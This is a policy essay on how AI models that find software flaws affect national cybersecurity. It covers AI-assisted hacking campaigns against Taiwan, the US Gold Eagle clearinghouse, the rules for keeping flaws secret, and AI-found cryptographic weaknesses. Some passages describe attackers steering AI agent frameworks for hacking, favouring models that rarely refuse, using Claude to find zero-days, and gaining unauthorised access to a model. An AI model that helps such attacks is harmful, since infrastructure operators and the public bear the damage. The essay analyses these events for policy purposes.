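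The hackers built the system on Hermes and OpenClaw, two open-source frameworks for directing a language model's work. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that they used open-source models but doesn't name them. Dream wrote that such a system needs careful human adjustment. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry described the attack as a mixture of manual work and AI agents.

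The ministry's statement is good evidence that the attack happened, but the case against China is weaker than in 2025. Dream identified a Chinese-language operator but didn't name a group, according to OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack*, and Dream declined to share its data with Reuters. Taiwan referred only to an "overseas source". It is reasonable to suspect China, given its record of hacking Taiwan, but the operator's language and China's motive don't prove that a state ordered the attack.

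Neither campaign required a model as good as Mythos Preview. The first happened before that model existed, and the second months before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* cites a Bloomberg report in which Taiwanese researchers say that Chinese state hackers mostly use DeepSeek, which is cheap and seldom refuses. The researchers also say that AI has let these hackers more than double the number of attacks they launch. More attacks may not mean more successful ones, but a lead in the best models doesn't stop a rival from using weaker ones to attack more often.

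### Why a patch doesn't remove an intruder

If a hacker used the flaw in the pump program on day 150, installing the fix on day 200 may not keep them out. By then they may have copied the engineer's password or created a new account, which would let them log in like any employee.

CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats* notes that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, relies on a system's own legitimate tools, so there may be no malicious program for antivirus software to detect. The group also routes its traffic through hijacked home and office devices, according to an April warning from CISA and allied agencies reported in Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026).

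American officials have spent nearly three years trying to remove Volt Typhoon from power and water companies. They believe it wants to be in place to disrupt infrastructure and slow an American military mobilisation. China denies any involvement. Dragos found that Volt Typhoon was still breaking into US utilities through 2025, sometimes with access that another group, SYLVANITE, had handed over. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reports that by then Volt Typhoon had moved beyond office networks and was taking sensor and operational data from equipment connected to the control systems.

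Such access could be valuable even if it caused only a short disruption. In a CSIS wargame in July, members of Congress defended American transport against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine during a crisis over Taiwan. The agent closed or slowed West Coast ports for three to five days. CSIS's *Red Kraken* argues that a delay of that length could matter a great deal when troops and munitions have to sail. The result depends on the rules of the game, but it explains why an attacker might keep its access for years without doing anything visible.

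To remove an intruder, an organisation has to search its network, change its passwords and sometimes rebuild or replace equipment. Kutscher describes how spies plant malware called BRICKSTORM on network devices, where it survives restarts and the usual clean-up. Some of these intrusions lasted nearly 400 days, but many companies delete their logs after 90 days and can then no longer see how the intruder got in.

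Rob Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, says several of the largest American power companies can find and remove Volt Typhoon. He doesn't expect water utilities ever to be able to do the same, and says there are compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find."

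## Does the government fix the flaws or keep them for attack?

The argument for a lead depends on the government using the time to fix flaws, but in the United States the government does not own the AI models that find them. Anthropic and OpenAI built the models, run them and decide who gets an account, though the government may pressure them. This limits how many flaws the government can keep for attack. When a Glasswing partner finds and fixes a flaw in its own product, no agency can keep that flaw secret. That leaves only the flaws that an agency finds itself, buys, or persuades a company to keep quiet about.

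### Which agencies have had the models

The NSA seems to have had early access to Mythos Preview. Soon after the model was announced, the security newsletter Resilient Cyber relayed reports that the NSA was using it, even though the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The White House budget office said it was not giving agencies access, while it looked into safeguards for a modified version.

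The NSA spies on foreign networks and protects the government's most sensitive systems. A model that finds flaws helps with both jobs, and the public doesn't know which one the NSA used it for. But the agency whose early access to the model is best known also had the strongest reason to keep any flaws it found secret so it could exploit them.

Executive Order 14409 formalized early government access to AI models. Under the text in the Federal Register, a developer can ask the government whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides using a classified test. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. The process is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

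Thirty days is about a seventh of a seven-month lead. If agencies use the month to test the model, software makers start their repairs a little later. But agencies could instead use it to look for flaws while almost nobody else can find and report the same ones with that model. The order calls for terms on confidentiality and permitted use, but sets no rule on what an agency must do with a flaw it finds.

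In practice the government has more control than the order suggests. Ten days after signing it, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Holding back a dangerous model may keep it from criminals for a while, but it also keeps it from the companies that write patches for hospitals.

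### How a report moves through Gold Eagle

The same order set up the main federal effort to fix flaws, giving the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for them with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The White House launched it on 14 July, twelve days late, under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

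From officials' descriptions, a report is meant to go through these steps:

1. A company, researcher or agency submits the flaw through VINCE, an online platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs.
2. Automated tools check whether the flaw is real and whether somebody has already reported it.
3. AI ranks the report by urgency and passes it to the institute's CERT Coordination Center, which has helped researchers and software makers deal with flaws since 1988.
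4. The center tells the software's maker. Engineers from industry and government help to prioritise and fix the worst flaws.
5. Gold Eagle tells operators about the patch, or about other protection if they can't install it.

Suppose two utilities' contractors both report the login flaw in the invented pump program. Gold Eagle should recognize that the reports describe the same flaw, so the maker investigates it only once. It could also tell the maker that foreign hackers have been probing water companies, which might persuade the maker to give the flaw higher priority.

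The last step may be the most useful. The government knows more than any software maker about which industries foreign hackers target, and small operators often don't know how a flaw affects them. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, called warning people and telling them what to do "a really important role for the government". Katie Moussouris, the specialist who reviewed Amazon's findings on Fable 5, said a well-run clearinghouse could "convert AI noise into defensive signal".

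### Why it can't make anyone fix anything

Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle cannot make a company write a patch or a utility install one. According to The Next Web's *The White House's Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws*, the White House did not name the agency that runs it day to day. The clearinghouse also does not supply engineers. The utility with one engineer would get a better warning about its pumps, but she would still wait until day 200 to install the fix.

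Most flaws will probably never pass through Gold Eagle. Researchers usually report straight to the software's maker, and Lorenc expects them to use Gold Eagle only when a flaw needs national coordination. Industry has also started its own hubs, including one from the Linux Foundation and another from IBM and Red Hat. Moussouris doubts that the CERT Coordination Center has enough analysts even for the reports it does get. Those reports could then wait for weeks or months, which would be a serious loss in a seven-month lead.

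Companies also have reasons to avoid the clearinghouse. A collection of unpatched flaws is a tempting target because a thief could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place", as Moussouris put it. Such a breach is plausible. Resilient Cyber cites a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos itself through a contractor. The NSA's involvement could also deter some companies. The order told the Treasury to consult the NSA in setting up the clearinghouse, and a company might wonder whether the agency's hackers will learn of a flaw it reports before customers get the fix.

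In Pape (2026), *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, a lawyer warns that a bank reporting its own weaknesses could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. At the launch, a senior official said that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), published in early September, the law firm Wiley Rein advised companies to check whether contracts could protect them if the law lapsed.

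It is hard to tell how much Gold Eagle has achieved. The White House said at the launch that it was already taking in and ranking flaws, but gave no numbers. A month later Moussouris urged the administration to record a baseline, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". Gold Eagle appears to have no public equivalent of Anthropic's dashboard, which shows how many of the company's reports of open-source flaws have led to a patch.

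### CISA's cuts

Alex Stamos told Cybersecurity Dive there was "no reason to recreate any of this" because Congress had already given CISA the job of warning operators about flaws. He would rather restore the agency's staff and its contacts with industry. Axios reported in mid-2025 that about 1,000 people, roughly a third of CISA's workforce, had left. Stamos says the administration also ended an important arrangement for working with companies and froze many partnerships with infrastructure operators.

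Ferren's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat* argued early in 2026 that the administration was cutting defence while planning more hacking of its own. Ferren, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, helped write the previous administration's cybersecurity strategy, so he isn't a neutral judge. But the administration did cut CISA, and in August the agency still had only an acting director, Nick Andersen. He told a security conference that the large number of findings from AI called for "ruthless prioritization".

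The executive order does not make up for this. It tells officials to expand a hiring programme and look for existing grants that could pay for AI tools to detect flaws, but it includes no new money, which only Congress can provide. The proposed $700 million cut to CISA's budget would make matters worse. The government seems to want the flaws fixed but wants others to pay most of the cost.

### How agencies decide what to keep

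American agencies that find a flaw the public doesn't know about are supposed to put it through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" here means the interests of different parts of government. The Commerce Department may want a flaw in a popular router fixed, while the CIA wants to use it.

The public rules come from a charter that the White House released in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw sends it to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies about ten departments and agencies. Those with an interest have five working days to respond. Their representatives then consider how widely the product is used, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage those others could do with it, and how valuable it is for spying, war or policing. If the representatives can't agree, they vote. Each year they review the flaws they have kept secret.

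The charter has gaps that matter for infrastructure. An agreement with a foreign partner, or with the company that sold the agency a flaw, may require the agency to keep that flaw secret. The process also excludes products designed without security, such as industrial controllers that accept any command.

The first official figures, which the journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025, show that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, including ten it had reviewed in earlier years. The government did not reveal how many it kept, so outsiders can't calculate what share it discloses. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its own review, but that percentage gives a minor bug the same weight as a way into every Windows computer.

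A committee that spends days on each flaw can review a few dozen a year. Glasswing's partners reported 129,000 flaws in four months. If agencies start finding flaws at a similar rate, they will have to automate these reviews or adopt a simple rule, such as disclosing every flaw unless somebody makes a strong case against it.

### "Nobody but us"

The NSA has long used a test it calls NOBUS, for "nobody but us". Keeping a flaw does little harm at home if only the United States could find or use it. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, told The Washington Post in 2013 that the agency need not feel obliged to get a weakness in encryption fixed if exploiting it takes "four acres of Cray computers in the basement".

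The test depends on a guess about what others can do, which can be wrong if someone else finds the flaw or steals it. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used the exploit behind WannaCry for more than five years before telling Microsoft. By then, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had obtained the exploit.

A first mover is unusually well placed to apply the test because for a while it has a tool that nobody else has, but it also knows roughly when others will have it too.

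### A game with two countries

Tyler Moore, Allan Friedman and Ariel Procaccia (2010), in *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?*, used game theory to study what rival states would do with the software flaws they find. In their model, two countries rely on the same software. A country that discovers a flaw can have it fixed, which protects both, or keep it as a weapon, which leaves its own people exposed. They also considered countries that can attack as soon as they find a flaw. Broadly, they found that states have a strong incentive to favour offence.

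A simpler example than their model, with invented numbers, shows why governments are tempted to keep flaws for attack. Countries A and B each find one flaw. A country gains 10 points by attacking with a flaw and loses 10 if it is attacked. Each country also loses 2 points for every flaw left open, because criminals find some of them.

| | B reports its flaw | B keeps its flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports its flaw** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −12, B: 8 |
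| **A keeps its flaw** | A: 8, B: −12 | A: −4, B: −4 |

A does better by keeping its flaw whether B reports its own (8 instead of 0) or keeps it (−4 instead of −12). The same is true for B, so both keep their flaws and end up with −4 each, although they would each have had 0 if both had reported. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Keeping a flaw gains A 10 points from attacking and loses it 2 to crime, so keeping is worth 8 points more than reporting, whatever B does. Both countries would report only if open flaws did much more damage at home, for example if each flaw lost them 12 points to crime instead of 2. An agency that doesn't have to answer for hospitals' losses may count that damage as close to zero, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to an intelligence service.

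The example leaves out a lot. It treats a fix as instant, although owners may take months to install one. It treats each country as a single player, although the Treasury and the NSA want different things. It also has only one round, whereas real governments deal with each other for decades. They might learn to hold back if they could see which flaws the other side was keeping, but they mostly can't.

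### Why a short lead favours reporting

The example also assumes that B never finds A's flaw. Suppose instead that there is some chance, r, that B finds it and attacks with it first. A then loses 10 points where it would have gained 10. The advantage of keeping the flaw becomes

**10 × (1 − r) − 10 × r − 2 = 8 − 20r**

Keeping a flaw is better than reporting it as long as r is below 40%. At the yearly rediscovery rate of about 6% that Ablon and Bogart measured, keeping a flaw for a year is worth nearly 7 points, so keeping flaws made some sense when people did the searching. If a rival's model would find 60% of the same flaws, the value of keeping one is −4 points, and A should report it.

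A lead helps with repair when American and Chinese models find the same flaws, but that overlap also makes it unwise to keep flaws for attack, because China is likely to find them too. If the models find different flaws, a secret flaw stays secret for longer, but early repairs achieve less. A government therefore can't consistently claim both that its lead lets it fix the flaws China would use and that nobody else will find the flaws it keeps.

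The government also can't safely wait until its lead is nearly over to report a flaw. The flaw in the pump program took 200 days to go from discovery to an installed fix. With a seven-month lead, an agency could wait about two weeks to report such a flaw before the delay left the pumps exposed to the rival.

### Why an early attack favours keeping

A short lead has the opposite effect on a government that plans to attack soon. If B has a 60% chance of finding the flaw within a year, and the risk is the same each month, its chance in the first month is about 7%. Keeping the flaw for that month is worth about 6.5 points, compared with −4 for the year. A government may also feel it should use a weapon that will soon be worthless while it still can.

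Keeping flaws for attack is dangerous in a crisis. If each side suspects that the other holds the same flaw, each has a reason to strike before the other does or before the software maker fixes it. The faster AI finds and fixes flaws, the stronger this pressure becomes. Moore and colleagues cover part of this problem in their case of countries that can attack at once.

Ferren gives a recent example of why armed forces want such tools. In the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the military's Cyber Command reportedly helped clear a path for special forces, and Trump said much of Caracas had lost power. Ferren argues that hacking is most useful in war when it supports other forces. He thinks it can do much less against China in peacetime, because China filters traffic from abroad, requires security controls and increasingly runs software made at home. That lowers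 the value of leaving flaws unfixed in American products, which American hospitals use more than Chinese hospitals do.

A spy agency may be able to exploit a flaw and still get it fixed. It could use the flaw to get into a foreign network, leave itself another way back in, and then report the flaw. Defenders would still be exposed in the meantime, but for weeks instead of years. A better AI model might also make agencies less tempted to hoard flaws, because it would find so many. An agency that needs 20 good exploits and has found 2,000 flaws can report the other 1,980. But the 20 it keeps will probably be in widely used firewalls and phones, and a rival would want the same ones.

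### Two sets of findings about cryptography

In late 2026 the American government had to deal with weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that scrambles messages and proves who sent them. These weaknesses were far more valuable than a flaw in one program. Most of the internet has relied on two methods, RSA and elliptic curves, which are safe only as long as certain calculations take impossibly long. For RSA, the calculation is splitting a huge number into its prime factors. A large quantum computer could do these calculations quickly, so in 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued post-quantum standards that depend on different mathematics. The two most important use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

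News reports sometimes ran together two sets of discoveries.

| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | An internal Claude model at Anthropic | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| What they concern | Lattice methods, including some related to the new standards | Some of the cryptography in use today |
| What is public | Four papers with computer-checked proofs, from 30 November | That the weaknesses exist, but not the method or the algorithms affected |
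| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Yes, for the main result | Not stated |
| Official reaction | NIST remains confident in its standards | The NSA urges an immediate move to the new standards |

The main lattice paper gives a much faster quantum method for solving certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in November that the method does not break NIST's two lattice standards, but expects it to improve. NIST said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and still trusted its standards.

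The unpublished findings are more urgent. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, have always existed and pose no immediate threat to the public, and that NIST's post-quantum standards do not share them. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, warned people about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", as quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). AI companies now have computing power comparable to Hayden's four acres of computers. According to VandeHei, the labs have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could if they used enough computing.

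### What the government did with them

VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress. The private talks had been going on since the summer. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency.

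On 2 December the NSA publicly called the discoveries, together with the existing worry about quantum computers, "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They could both be true if an attack is possible but so expensive that, for now, only a few organisations could carry it out.

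The request to pause is hard to interpret. It may have been meant to keep China from stealing the work, which VandeHei says some intelligence officials feared, since a company can't leak a method it hasn't developed. But the NSA also breaks codes, and confining the research to a group close to the agency would let it learn early which codes were about to fail. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the agency pushed back on 8 December against the reports of a pause. A day later, Cimpanu (2026), in *Cobalt Strike revokes all licenses after hack*, listed as a news item that Anthropic was stopping encryption research.

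The public warning is the best evidence that the government put defence first. It came sooner than even the companies had expected, and an agency that wanted only to exploit the weaknesses would be very unlikely to tell the world to abandon the affected methods. But the warning came several months after the first private talks, and operators could have used that time to start replacing their systems.

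The NSA also didn't have to give up much by warning people about the old cryptography. Once a browser flaw is public, the browser's maker can fix it within days, and the exploit loses most of its value. But everyone, in China as well as America, will need years to replace the old cryptography, so an agency could tell its own side to switch and keep reading the messages of those who hadn't. No public evidence shows that the NSA is doing this, but the warning doesn't rule it out.

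### Goldwasser's objection

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, argued in Fortune on 4 December for careful disclosure but against slowing research. In her essay, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, she said that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both have a stake in the issue, cited her in their statement. They also said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

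The labs' own experience supports her. Two companies working separately found weaknesses within months of each other. They haven't said whether these were the same weaknesses, so the overlap is unknown, but the timing is some evidence against the assumption that "nobody but us" can find them. If Chinese developers are about as far behind in mathematics as they are in hacking, they could make comparable discoveries by the spring of 2027. The warning itself may speed them up, since mathematicians everywhere can learn from it that there is something to find.

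A pause would still make sense for the last step, building a working attack, because defenders don't need one to know that they should move to the new standards. It makes less sense for testing those standards, because much of the world is about to rely on lattices and it would be better to learn of a serious weakness before the move. Three of Anthropic's four papers support the security of some lattice systems.

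### Why new cryptography takes longer than a patch

A patch usually works on a machine as soon as the owner installs it, but two machines can switch to a new cryptographic method only when both support it. If a utility upgrades its office computers but its pump controllers support only the old method, the office computers have to keep using the old method to communicate with them.

Web browsing has been easy to move to post-quantum encryption because a few companies control most browsers and large websites. Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it handled already used it. Digital signatures, which prove that a message or a software update is genuine, are harder to replace. A common elliptic-curve signature takes up 64 bytes, while the smallest version of NIST's main lattice signature takes up 2,420. The extra size makes little difference on a laptop,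 but a pump station that sends data over an old radio link at 1,200 bits per second would need about 16 seconds to send each signature, up from less than half a second.

Some equipment can't switch to a new signature method. A controller may check its updates using the old method and a key stored permanently in a chip. Anyone who could forge the signature could install their own software, and the owner could fully fix the problem only by replacing the controller.

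In a 2024 draft, NIST proposed to phase out RSA and elliptic curves by 2035. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA already had a deadline of 1 January 2027 in its programme for national security systems and now wants the systems' owners to speed up. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, with all their money and engineers, plan to finish moving their own systems to quantum-resistant encryption only in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after the warning and perhaps a year after the private talks began. A hospital or a water company will need much longer, because it depends on suppliers who have barely started.

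Even replacing the cryptography quickly would come too late for some secrets. The NSA warns that adversaries are already recording encrypted data to decrypt once they can. A hospital that changes its cryptography in 2028 would protect the records it sends from then on, but not those that someone copied in 2026.

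## Who gains when one country patches first, and how do the others react?

The NSA's warning about old cryptography was public, so Chinese banks can act on it as easily as American ones. Most patches are public too, so whether a lead makes a country safer than its rival depends on which software the country repairs and how the rival reacts.

### Whose software gets fixed?

| Software | Examples | Who is safer after a fix |
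|---|---|---|
| Shared | Linux, web browsers, encryption libraries, routers sold worldwide | Everyone who installs it, in any country |
| National | Kylin, a Chinese operating system; an American agency's payment system | Almost only the country that runs it |
| Operator-specific | A bank's in-house code, a utility's firewall settings | One organisation |

Suppose two countries each have 100 serious flaws in their infrastructure: 60 in shared software, 24 in national software and 16 in code or settings that belong to single operators. The first mover repairs half of each group, leaving 50 flaws. Its rival has no AI model and only installs the 30 shared fixes, leaving 70. The rival gets three-fifths of the first mover's benefit without finding any flaws itself, and the 20 extra flaws it still has are all in national software or in single operators' code and settings.

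These proportions are invented, but much of the early access did go to shared software, because Glasswing's largest members make it and Anthropic scanned open-source projects itself. Analysts in China at IDC, a consulting firm, still expected the country to lose out. In a comment translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, they wrote that Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies rely heavily on open-source software and general-purpose operating systems, in which Mythos had found many serious flaws. They said Glasswing's members could fix these quickly, while Chinese companies would have to find and patch them alone. However, Chinese companies would have to do so only until a fix for the shared software came out.

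Shared fixes change the balance between countries only if one country installs them faster. American utilities often take months to install fixes, so they can't count on being faster.

China has spent years replacing foreign programs with its own, which protects it if the United States stops supplying them. But few people outside China search the Chinese programs for flaws and report them. *Before parity*, an essay in China Books Review, suggests that China may come to see homegrown software as a greater weakness than American sanctions. It adds that the surveillance built into major Chinese platforms gives a capable attacker more to target.

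National software also weakens the argument against hoarding flaws. In the earlier two-country example, a government that kept a flaw in shared software secret left its own people exposed, so keeping it was no longer worthwhile once the rival had a 40% chance of finding it. If only China runs the program, the United States risks nothing at home. Keeping the flaw secret is then worth 10 × (1 − r) points, where r is the chance that China finds and repairs it first. That value is positive unless China is certain to do so. A short lead may therefore give the NSA a reason to report a flaw in Linux, but that reason doesn't apply to a flaw in Kylin.

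### "One-way transparency"

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360 Security Technology, made nearly the same point at a conference in Beijing on 24 June. According to the transcript in Sina's *Full Text of Zhou Hongyi's Speech at ISC.AI 2026* (2026), he described Glasswing much as its supporters do, as a check-up that lets the United States repair its own flaws before others catch up. But he also said that American agencies would be sure to turn the same capability into a weapon, and that their opponents couldn't know what the agencies had found.

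Zhou warned of a second "one-way transparency". He described the first as the long period when foreign state hackers hid inside Chinese networks. 360 says ending this took 20 years. In the second, American organisations could scan Chinese software with Mythos, while China could not examine the model. In *Mutually assured disruption?*, Shen (2026) reports that Zhou wanted China to have a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability", like that of states with nuclear weapons.

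He also had a product to sell. That day 360 launched Tulongfeng, a team of AI agents that searches for flaws using language models, a library of known flaws and the methods of human experts. A second system, Yitianzhen, sorts alerts and responds to attacks. According to the company's press text in Caijing's *Zhou Hongyi: AI Overwhelms the Cybersecurity Industry* (2026), Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, and regulators had confirmed 105 of them, or about 3%. The text doesn't say how many of the rest regulators had examined.

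In that text Zhou says Tulongfeng already has the same capability as Mythos. But he acknowledged that American models were 20 to 30% more capable, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* (2026). Perhaps he meant that the team of agents makes up for weaker models. Emilio Iasiello, an intelligence analyst who writes for OODA Loop, thinks the announcement matters whether or not anyone can verify the numbers, because it suggests that Beijing now sees automated flaw-finding as a national capability.

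360 also started its own version of Glasswing. The first members include the makers of the Kylin and UnionTech operating systems, the chip designers Hygon and Phytium, and China Mobile's cloud business. Most of them make domestic software, which benefits least from patches made elsewhere. But many other companies in China can't use 360's tool, Tulongfeng. Gartner analysts Chen, Zhao and Yu (2026) call this a "double exclusion" in *360 Launches a Response to Claude Mythos*, because these companies can't use Mythos either.

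Some Chinese commentators defended Anthropic. According to ChinaTalk, a security researcher who goes by Wen'an told a technology outlet that it made sense to let big companies check their software first. Li Yan disagrees. He works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank widely linked to the Ministry of State Security. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) calls the arrangement an "exclusive AI club" and concludes that China needs technology it controls itself.

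### What Chinese officials said

China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had become the main battlefield of global technological competition. His article appeared in *Zhongguo Wangxin*, the magazine of China's internet regulator, and Caixin's *State Security Minister Chen Yixin Writes on AI Governance* (2026) reproduces its opening. The first of the six risks he listed was the political risk that hostile people would use AI to spread rumours cheaply. He also described Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, and wrote that some countries could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, and that this endangered China's critical infrastructure.

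Martin notes that Chen didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China, and didn't mention China's own hacking. A few days earlier, Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, that used Claude to search for flaws automatically and found several zero-days in a major security product. Exclusion from Glasswing evidently hadn't stopped everyone in China from using American models to find flaws.

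In public, Chinese leaders also present themselves as defenders of open technology. At a conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping urged countries to oppose putting one nation's security above others', according to Xinhua's *Strengthen Risk Awareness, Ensure Safety and Control* (2026). Another article in *Zhongguo Wangxin* (2026) retells how American closed models refused to help Hugging Face during a break-in, while a Chinese open model helped. The story is true, and it is useful to a government that wants other countries to adopt Chinese models.

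### Beijing's two-day rule

China can also learn of flaws early without having the best model. Since September 2021, its regulations have required companies that supply hardware or software in China to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The regulations also forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker.

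That December, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months. An Alibaba engineer had told the Apache Software Foundation about a critical flaw in Log4j, a program that millions of servers use to keep records, but the company hadn't promptly told the ministry.

If the rule covered the maker of the invented pump program, the ministry would learn of the flaw by day 3. That is 37 days before the patch comes out and 197 days before the American utility installs it. The ministry could use that time to warn Chinese operators. But in 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traced how such reports can reach bodies that work with the Ministry of State Security. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the rule was probably one reason Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days.

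American companies have no equivalent duty, since reporting to Gold Eagle is voluntary.

China's vulnerability-reporting rule makes a lead in AI hacking less valuable in two ways. As Chinese models improve, the state learns early about the flaws they find in Chinese products. A foreign company that sells in China may also have to report flaws that Mythos finds in its code before it has a fix, so the first mover's discoveries could reach its rival within days. Jeffrey Ding pointed out, however, that the rule is vague about whom it covers.

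### Why repair can look like preparation for attack

In a security dilemma, one state takes steps to protect itself, another sees them as a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones.

Flaw-finding meets the first condition because a model searches a program the same way whether its user wants to repair it or break into it. No public evidence shows that American spies have Anthropic's long list of unreported flaws. But an analyst in Beijing cannot check this, and cannot tell from outside whether the flaws are awaiting repair or being kept for attacks.

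A country that wants to reassure its rival can publish fixes quickly and spend more on isolating critical systems from other networks. Publishing a fix makes its intentions easier to interpret, because letting everyone repair a flaw gives up most of the flaw's value as a weapon. Isolation, such as separating a water plant's pumps from its office network, doesn't threaten anyone.

Repairing infrastructure can still alarm a rival that already has access to it. If American utilities are about to remove Volt Typhoon, the group may have to use its access or lose it. Suppose that access would be worth 100 points to China in a war over Taiwan and 10 in peacetime, and that retaliation for a peacetime attack would do 30 points of damage. Attacking in peacetime would then leave China 20 points worse off, even if it were certain to lose the access next month. But if war looks likely within days, China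 would risk losing the full 100 points by waiting.

In peacetime, a rival would do better to replace its lost access with new break-ins, which is roughly what the public record shows. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a contractor group that the FBI calls QTFY, whose clients included China's security ministry and its army. The group operated from May 2018 until June 2026, when it scanned an American election system without success. The Justice Department seized its domains in August. Before Mythos Preview came out, Taiwan counted 2.4 million attempted intrusions a day into its government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025. Chinese state hackers later more than doubled their attacks with AI's help, but the availability of cheap models that rarely refuse requests explains the increase at least as well as fear of American repairs does.

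There is no publicly known case since April of China sabotaging American infrastructure because it was about to lose access to it. The clearest reaction has been to build rival tools, which fits the milder form of the dilemma, an arms race. But we can't rule out the more dangerous form from this evidence, because the two countries have not been on the brink of war during this period.

The main reply to the dilemma is that better defence makes attacks less rewarding. A rival has less reason to strike first if it expects an attack on the power grid to fail, or the grid to recover within hours. Iasiello doubts that finding flaws will produce this kind of defence, because attackers need only one. His objection applies less to network isolation and manual controls.

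Fixing the security flaws in American utilities may alarm Chinese planners if they see their access to those utilities as a deterrent. Missile defences similarly alarmed both Cold War powers because they threatened each side's ability to retaliate, and a 1972 treaty limited them. But hidden access is a poor deterrent, because China denies having any and can't prove that it has access without helping the Americans find and remove it.

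### What allies received

Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, but many allied organisations joined Glasswing only in the June expansion, when about a quarter of the seven-month lead had passed. Ten days after that expansion, the United States issued an order against foreign use of Anthropic's newest models. The first exemptions, on 26 June, went to trusted American institutions and Anthropic's foreign employees, so users abroad had to wait longer.

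In *Sovereign by necessity?*, University of Surrey researchers Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) treat this as a warning to every country without a leading AI developer. They argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that another government can end that access within days without consulting its allies. Attackers keep their open-weight models and stolen accounts, so a country could lose the best tools for defence while still facing hackers with nearly the same capability. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

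Woodward and Rogoyski don't think most countries can solve this by building their own AI models. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the leading models. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about five megawatts, while a single cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much.

They recommend cheaper protection. A government can negotiate guarantees of access, use suppliers in more than one country, and keep an open-weight model on its own computers. Enough computing to run such models for government and infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Operators should also practise switching to the backup.

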